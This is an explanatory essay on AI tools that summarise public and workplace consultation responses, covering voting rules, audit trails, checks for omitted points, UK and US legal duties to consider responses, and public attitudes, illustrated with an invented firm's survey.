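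Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on simulated voters played by a language model. They scored each winning statement by the share of voters they would have to ignore so that no group could block it, so zero is best. On abortion, the most contentious case for the Schulze method, its average score was 0.011, compared with 0.001 for a rule designed around the veto. So although the Schulze method's flaw is serious in principle, it had little effect in this test.

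The same study found a larger problem with using a model to determine what counts as common ground. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, statements on abortion that a model wrote without any information about them scored 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for statements picked at random (lower is better). Giving the model descriptions of 20 of the voters reduced the score to 0.11. A workforce can also differ greatly from the general public, so a firm should not rely on a model's general estimate of what people will accept.

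Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that the voting rule is a separate part of the system, so an organiser could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. Deciding how much weight to give them would be another framing choice for whoever runs the system.

Getting people to participate is a harder problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey did not show them what such a system produces, which might have changed some minds. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator works. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them, which would save time, but a representative could raise the machine faults only if it had information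 about them.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Protects large minorities | Protects rare reasons | Shows conflict | Needs extra input from participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFER | Partly, if the prompt names their side | No | Yes, as proportions | No |
| Polis, ranked by consensus | Yes, if they vote as a group | Only if someone submits the reason and other groups agree | No, but the full report does | Votes on statements |
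| Generative social choice, five statements | Yes, from 20% of respondents | No | Yes | Long answers and ratings, in the pilot |
| PROSE | Yes, in proportion to their size | Yes, if the word budget is large enough | Yes | No |
| Habermas Machine | Usually, but with no guarantee | Only if someone in the group raises the reason | No | Rankings and critiques |
| Habermas Machine with a proportional veto | Yes, against the statements they like least | No | No | Rankings and critiques |

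The entries for PROSE describe guarantees proved on the assumption that the model makes few mistakes. Nobody has yet tested PROSE on a real consultation with real readers.

A firm that already has its 1,000 comments and no time to go back to its employees can use only REFER or PROSE. It would benefit from adding a separate search for rare points, like the one the Department for Transport's tool runs, because REFER doesn't look for them and PROSE looks only for statements that enough people share. If the firm has time, it could put each rare point to the whole workforce as a statement on Polis. The board would then find out whether the handover of faults worries 40 people or 500, and the maintenance workers would not have to depend on a summariser to pass on their concern.

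## Publishing, checking and contesting a summary

A good method can still be misused. The invented firm could run PROSE with a generous word limit, and the head of human resources could then delete the sentence about machine faults from the summary. To prevent that, the firm needs records of what happened to the responses, and people outside her office who can check those records.

Writing at Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck names five standards for AI-assisted listening. A summary should be faithful to what people said and preserve their plurality and disagreement. Readers should be able to trace it to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it. What an institution hears should also connect clearly to what it decides. A summary can meet some standards and fail others. For example, "Some raised operational concerns" is arguably faithful to the maintenance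 workers' comments, but it hides how they differ from the complaints about pay. The connection to decisions is the hardest standard to check, because a board can read a summary that meets the other four and still ignore it.

### Links from claims to responses

If every sentence in the summary links to the comments behind it, a board member who reads about "operational concerns" can open the link and find 40 mechanics describing machine faults. This restores some of the evidence that uncertainty absorption removes. It also exposes invented quotations, since a simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the responses. Adding the links takes little work if the tool already records which themes it assigned to each response.

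Links from the summary to the responses can't reveal an omission, because a missing point has no sentence to click on. The commissioner also needs links from each response to the parts of the summary that reflect it, and a list of responses with no link. If the codebook had no theme for the handover of faults, many of the 40 comments would be on that list. A comment that also mentioned pay would be left off because its point about pay would be linked, so the tool should also mark uncovered sentences within responses.

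The Consultation Institute expects departments to need better audit trails linking themes to people's exact words, because members of the public who use AI will ask harder questions about how responses were interpreted. Decision makers may still never open those links, but a department could check by logging how often they do.

### Publishing the responses and the method

Publication makes it harder to present a framing choice as neutral, because outsiders can see the choice and try another. Because Canada released its consultation responses, Mahajan (2026) could estimate, in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, that two official summaries effectively excluded about one respondent in six. Mahajan counted respondents as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average, which would give roughly that share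 for most summaries. The more useful finding is therefore that exclusion was concentrated among critics of AI.

In 1999 a British minister told Parliament that his department put copies of responses in its libraries unless respondents had asked for confidentiality (Hansard, 1999). Publishing responses in a file that anyone can download and search threatens privacy more than keeping paper copies in a library. At the firm, colleagues could work out who wrote the comment about the oil leak. The firm could instead let a union representative or an outside auditor read the comments in confidence, but everyone else would then have to trust that person.

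Privacy is rarely a reason to withhold the prompts or the codebook, since they don't need to contain anything about individual respondents. A record of edits is also fairly safe to publish if it leaves out quotations. It might show, for example, that an official merged "handover of faults" into "operational concerns", and why.

A better objection to publishing prompts is that respondents could tailor their answers to them. The commissioner can avoid this by giving the prompt to an outsider before the consultation opens and publishing it after the consultation closes. If the outsider also receives a log of every run, the commissioner can't secretly pick her favourite from several summaries.

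### Running the analysis more than once

Repeated runs show which parts of a summary depend on chance, the model or the instructions. The firm could tell the board that the handover of faults appeared in 28 of 40 summaries under one set of instructions and 16 of 40 under another, so the board would know that the choice of instructions affected what it read.

A few runs of each set are not enough to compare them. If the point appeared in seven of ten summaries under one set and four of ten under the other, the gap could easily be due to luck. With true rates of 70% and 40%, the firm would need about 40 runs of each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At about £5 a run, that would cost about £400.

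This comparison requires someone to know which point to look for. To find unexpected points, the commissioner can list everything that appears in at least one run and have a person check the list against the responses. The list will still lack anything that every run omits, so disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement.

### Searching for rare but serious points

A person can also search for the points that would do the most harm if the board missed them, such as dangers to people or breaches of the law. Suppose 100 of the firm's comments mention machines, faults or safety, including 30 of the 40 from maintenance workers. An analyst who reads those 100 will find all 30, whereas 100 comments chosen at random would include about four. The work takes perhaps an hour or two. But the analyst will find only the kinds of danger she thought to look for, so she should ask people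 who work with the machines what to search for.

The 2011 consultation on HS2, a planned British high-speed railway, provides some evidence for having people read responses separately. A contractor analysed the responses, while officials read those from "key stakeholders" themselves. The contractor did not consider the full response on compensation for homeowners from the HS2 Action Alliance, a campaign group, but the officials had read it, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. However, their reading favoured organisations that they already thought important, and the 40 maintenance workers would not have counted as key stakeholders.

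Decision makers can do some of this reading themselves. The minister David Laws told a committee that he and his colleagues read officials' summaries of consultation responses but "sometimes go behind them", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

### Letting respondents correct the summary

The maintenance workers would notice that their point was missing from a draft far sooner than an official would. Consultation Guru describes software that the Dutch company Dembrane sells for live events. Participants talk in small groups and record themselves on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations and identifies themes. The participants, who know what they said, can then check, challenge and refine its analysis before they leave the room.

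Dembrane claims almost 3,000 projects, which is evidence of demand but not of better summaries. The best experimental evidence that participants' corrections help comes from the Habermas Machine, but its groups had only about five members, who all had time to read and reply.

The firm could email a draft to all 1,000 employees and give them a week to object. If each of the 40 maintenance workers had only a 10% chance of reading it and complaining, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one complaint would be 98.5% (1 − 0.9<sup>40</sup>). If only one person had made a point, the chance of that person complaining would be 10%, so respondent review works much better for a small group than for a lone expert.

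Each respondent could also check how the tool had classified her own comment. Fulay and colleagues built a system that placed people on a chart by their predicted support for a policy and gave them a control to use if they disagreed with their placement. At the firm, an employee classed as a supporter could use a similar control to add that she would accept the merged shift only if it ended by six o'clock.

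Reviews add delay, and organised groups may use them to demand more space in the summary. The commissioner can limit this by keeping the original draft, listing the corrections beside it and not counting a correction as a second response. She also has to give anonymous respondents a way to find their comments, such as a private code.

### The duty to consider responses in the UK

UK public bodies that consult people generally have to follow the four Gunning principles, named after a 1985 court case. A judgment about traffic restrictions in West Dulwich, London, gives their wording (ICLR, 2025). A body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and take the product of the consultation "conscientiously" into account.

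These rules apply only when a body is proposing a specific decision that is likely to affect a person or a defined group directly, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Claimant fails in judicial review over SEND review consultation*. HSF Kramer's *Consultation or general information gathering* (2024) describes a ruling that the rules did not apply to a question about how existing arrangements worked, even though it was in a document labelled a consultation. Some of the calls for evidence that departments analyse with AI may therefore fall outside the rules.

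Where the duty applies, ministers don't have to read every response. The Australian judgment *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), which English courts have followed, allows a minister to rely on a departmental summary. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the decision is unlawful. English courts have ruled against several decision makers for similar reasons:

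| Decision | What the decision maker failed to consider |
|---|---|
| Compensation for homeowners near HS2 (judgment in 2013) | A campaign group's detailed comparison of the options |
| Closure of Wimbledon police station (2018) | An argument for waiting to see whether new technology made its front counter redundant |
| National planning policy on fracking (2019) | New reports on climate effects that respondents had cited |
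| Traffic restrictions in West Dulwich (2025) | A 53-page submission that included accident data |

Wolfe (2020) explains in *Who needs to know what* that, in the fracking case, civil servants told the minister that respondents opposed fracking. They did not mention the reports, so the minister learned people's position without their reasons. A firm makes the same mistake if it counts the maintenance workers as opponents and omits the machine faults, although the Gunning principles do not bind private firms.

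The HS2 judgment is the most relevant to AI. The judge accepted that officials had considered the Alliance's response properly, but found that the minister had not. The law does not assume that a minister knows something because her officials do. By the same reasoning, a department could hardly defend a decision by showing that its software had processed every response.

Courts tolerate poor summaries to some extent. The West Dulwich judge called the council's account of a heated public meeting "a masterclass in selective partial reporting" because it was misleading, although it contained no false statement. The judge still held that the consultation as a whole was lawful, and ruled against the council because it had not considered the 53 pages. In the police station case, the judges called the summary of responses "not adequate", according to Leigh Day's *High Court says decision to close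 police station unlawful*, but did not quash the other closures. Laird (2025) points out in *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025* that a court must also refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake.

No UK court appears to have decided whether a decision maker can read only an AI summary of consultation responses. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), a presentation by two barristers, says automated decision-making raises challenges over giving reasons, delegation and the fettering of discretion, but it cites no ruling on AI analysis of consultation responses. Existing cases suggest the answer will depend more on what the summary omits than on who or what wrote it.

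The Consultation Institute asks what standard of audit would convince a court that officials had considered responses properly. The West Dulwich case partly answers this. The council showed that two officers had received the 53-page submission, but the report behind the decision did not mention it, so the judge seriously doubted that anyone had considered it. A department should at least be able to show where each substantial submission appears in the advice to the decision maker.

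### The duty to respond in the United States

US law is more specific about how an agency must respond to comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a rule must normally invite comments, consider the relevant material in them and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments. Courts generally treat a comment as significant if it raises a relevant point that, if correct, would require changing the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked the EPA from enforcing an air-pollution rule against the challengers because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection.

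A tool that drops one significant comment therefore creates a greater legal risk than one that miscounts thousands of form letters. The duty to respond also partly meets Noveck's last standard, since the agency has to explain in public how it assessed the comment.

*When "Government-Approved" LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* argues that demographic bias in summaries may breach the Act's mandate for equal consideration of all public input. This overstates the law, because the Act requires agencies to consider relevant material and does not mention equal consideration. A court would probably care more about whether the agency had missed an argument than about wording such as "she urges" in its summary.

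In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about fees at livestock markets, the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence, as long as the official who decides also considers it. How far this applies to software is probably an open question.

### What employees can demand

Employees of a private firm have to rely on other laws. In Great Britain, the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 apply to firms with at least 50 employees. If 2% of the workforce, and at least 15 people, ask for an agreement on consultation, the employer normally has to negotiate one. The 40 maintenance workers could make that request by themselves. If the negotiations fail, default rules let elected representatives give their opinion on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised, and the employer must give them a reasoned response.

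These rules would let a representative raise the machine faults with management directly, whatever the survey summary contained, but they don't give representatives a right to read their colleagues' survey comments. An employee can ask for the personal data the firm holds about her. Unless the survey is truly anonymous, that data may include her comment and the themes attached to it. Lewin and Clapp also list new UK safeguards for automated decisions, including a right to contest those decisions. The safeguards concern decisions about individuals, so they probably don't cover a summary of 1,000 comments.

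German employees have more power over the tool itself. Since 2021, works councils, which employees elect, have been entitled to call in an expert when they have to assess their employer's use of AI. The employer normally pays. The expert could ask to see the prompt or propose running a second one.

### What the public thinks

The innovation charity Nesta asked 144 people about Consult in 18 workshops in May and June 2025. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report For the AI tool ‘Consult’* (2025) found that 67% thought the tool would benefit the consultation process and 10% disagreed. 45% said the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29% said they did not.

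Participants could choose up to three safeguards that mattered most to them. Of the participants, 85% chose human oversight, and more than half chose clear records and guidelines for staff. They were often surprised that such measures were not already mandatory. Some doubted that the tool could understand slang, sarcasm or emotional language, and members of the public in the Department for Transport's 2023 research had similar doubts about poorly written responses. After hearing about the developers' precautions, over 75% were still concerned that someone might manipulate the model.

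These results come from people who had spent about three and a half hours learning about the tool from videos. The developer had checked the video scripts for accuracy and balance. A quarter of the participants came from North East England, which has about 4% of the UK's population. The panel is useful for finding out what people worry about once they understand the tool, but its percentages are a weak guide to national opinion.

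Participants disagreed about whether to tell the public about the AI. Several groups thought this might put people off responding. One participant wanted to know even without understanding how the tool worked. Nesta recommends telling people and monitoring how many respond and who they are. It also advises departments to record how they chose the themes. The developers accepted the recommendations and said they would work with users on good record keeping. Nesta would require a new assessment if people no longer verified and approved Consult's themes.

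### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Checks can cancel the saving that justified the tool. The 22 hours that experts spent on the Water Commission's 50,000 responses were a small part of what a complete check would have taken, judging by the pace of checking in other trials:

| Amount of checking | Hours | Working days of 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| What the Water Commission's experts did | 22 | 3 |
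| Every response, at the median pace of the Scottish trial (23 seconds) | 319 | 43 |
| Every response, at the pace of the Department for Transport's officials (160 minutes per 100) | 1,333 | 178 |

The government estimates that an average consultation takes about 150 days to process by hand. The Water Commission's was much larger, so the tool might have saved some time there even with the slowest check. For a typical consultation, though, checking everything at the transport officials' pace could take much of the time the tool was meant to save.

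A department can learn how often the tool makes mistakes by checking a random sample of responses. At the Scottish pace, staff could review about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within two percentage points, whether the consultation received 50,000 responses or 500,000. But a random sample could easily miss a rare point, so a department with 22 hours could spend a few of them on a smaller sample and the rest on the codebook, the responses with no theme and the search for serious points.

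The objection is stronger for small exercises, because writing a prompt, checking a codebook and keeping records take almost as long for 1,000 responses as for 50,000. At 23 seconds each, one person could read all of the firm's comments in less than seven hours. The tool might save the head of human resources a day that she then spends on the checks, in which case she could ask somebody who knows the machines to read everything instead.
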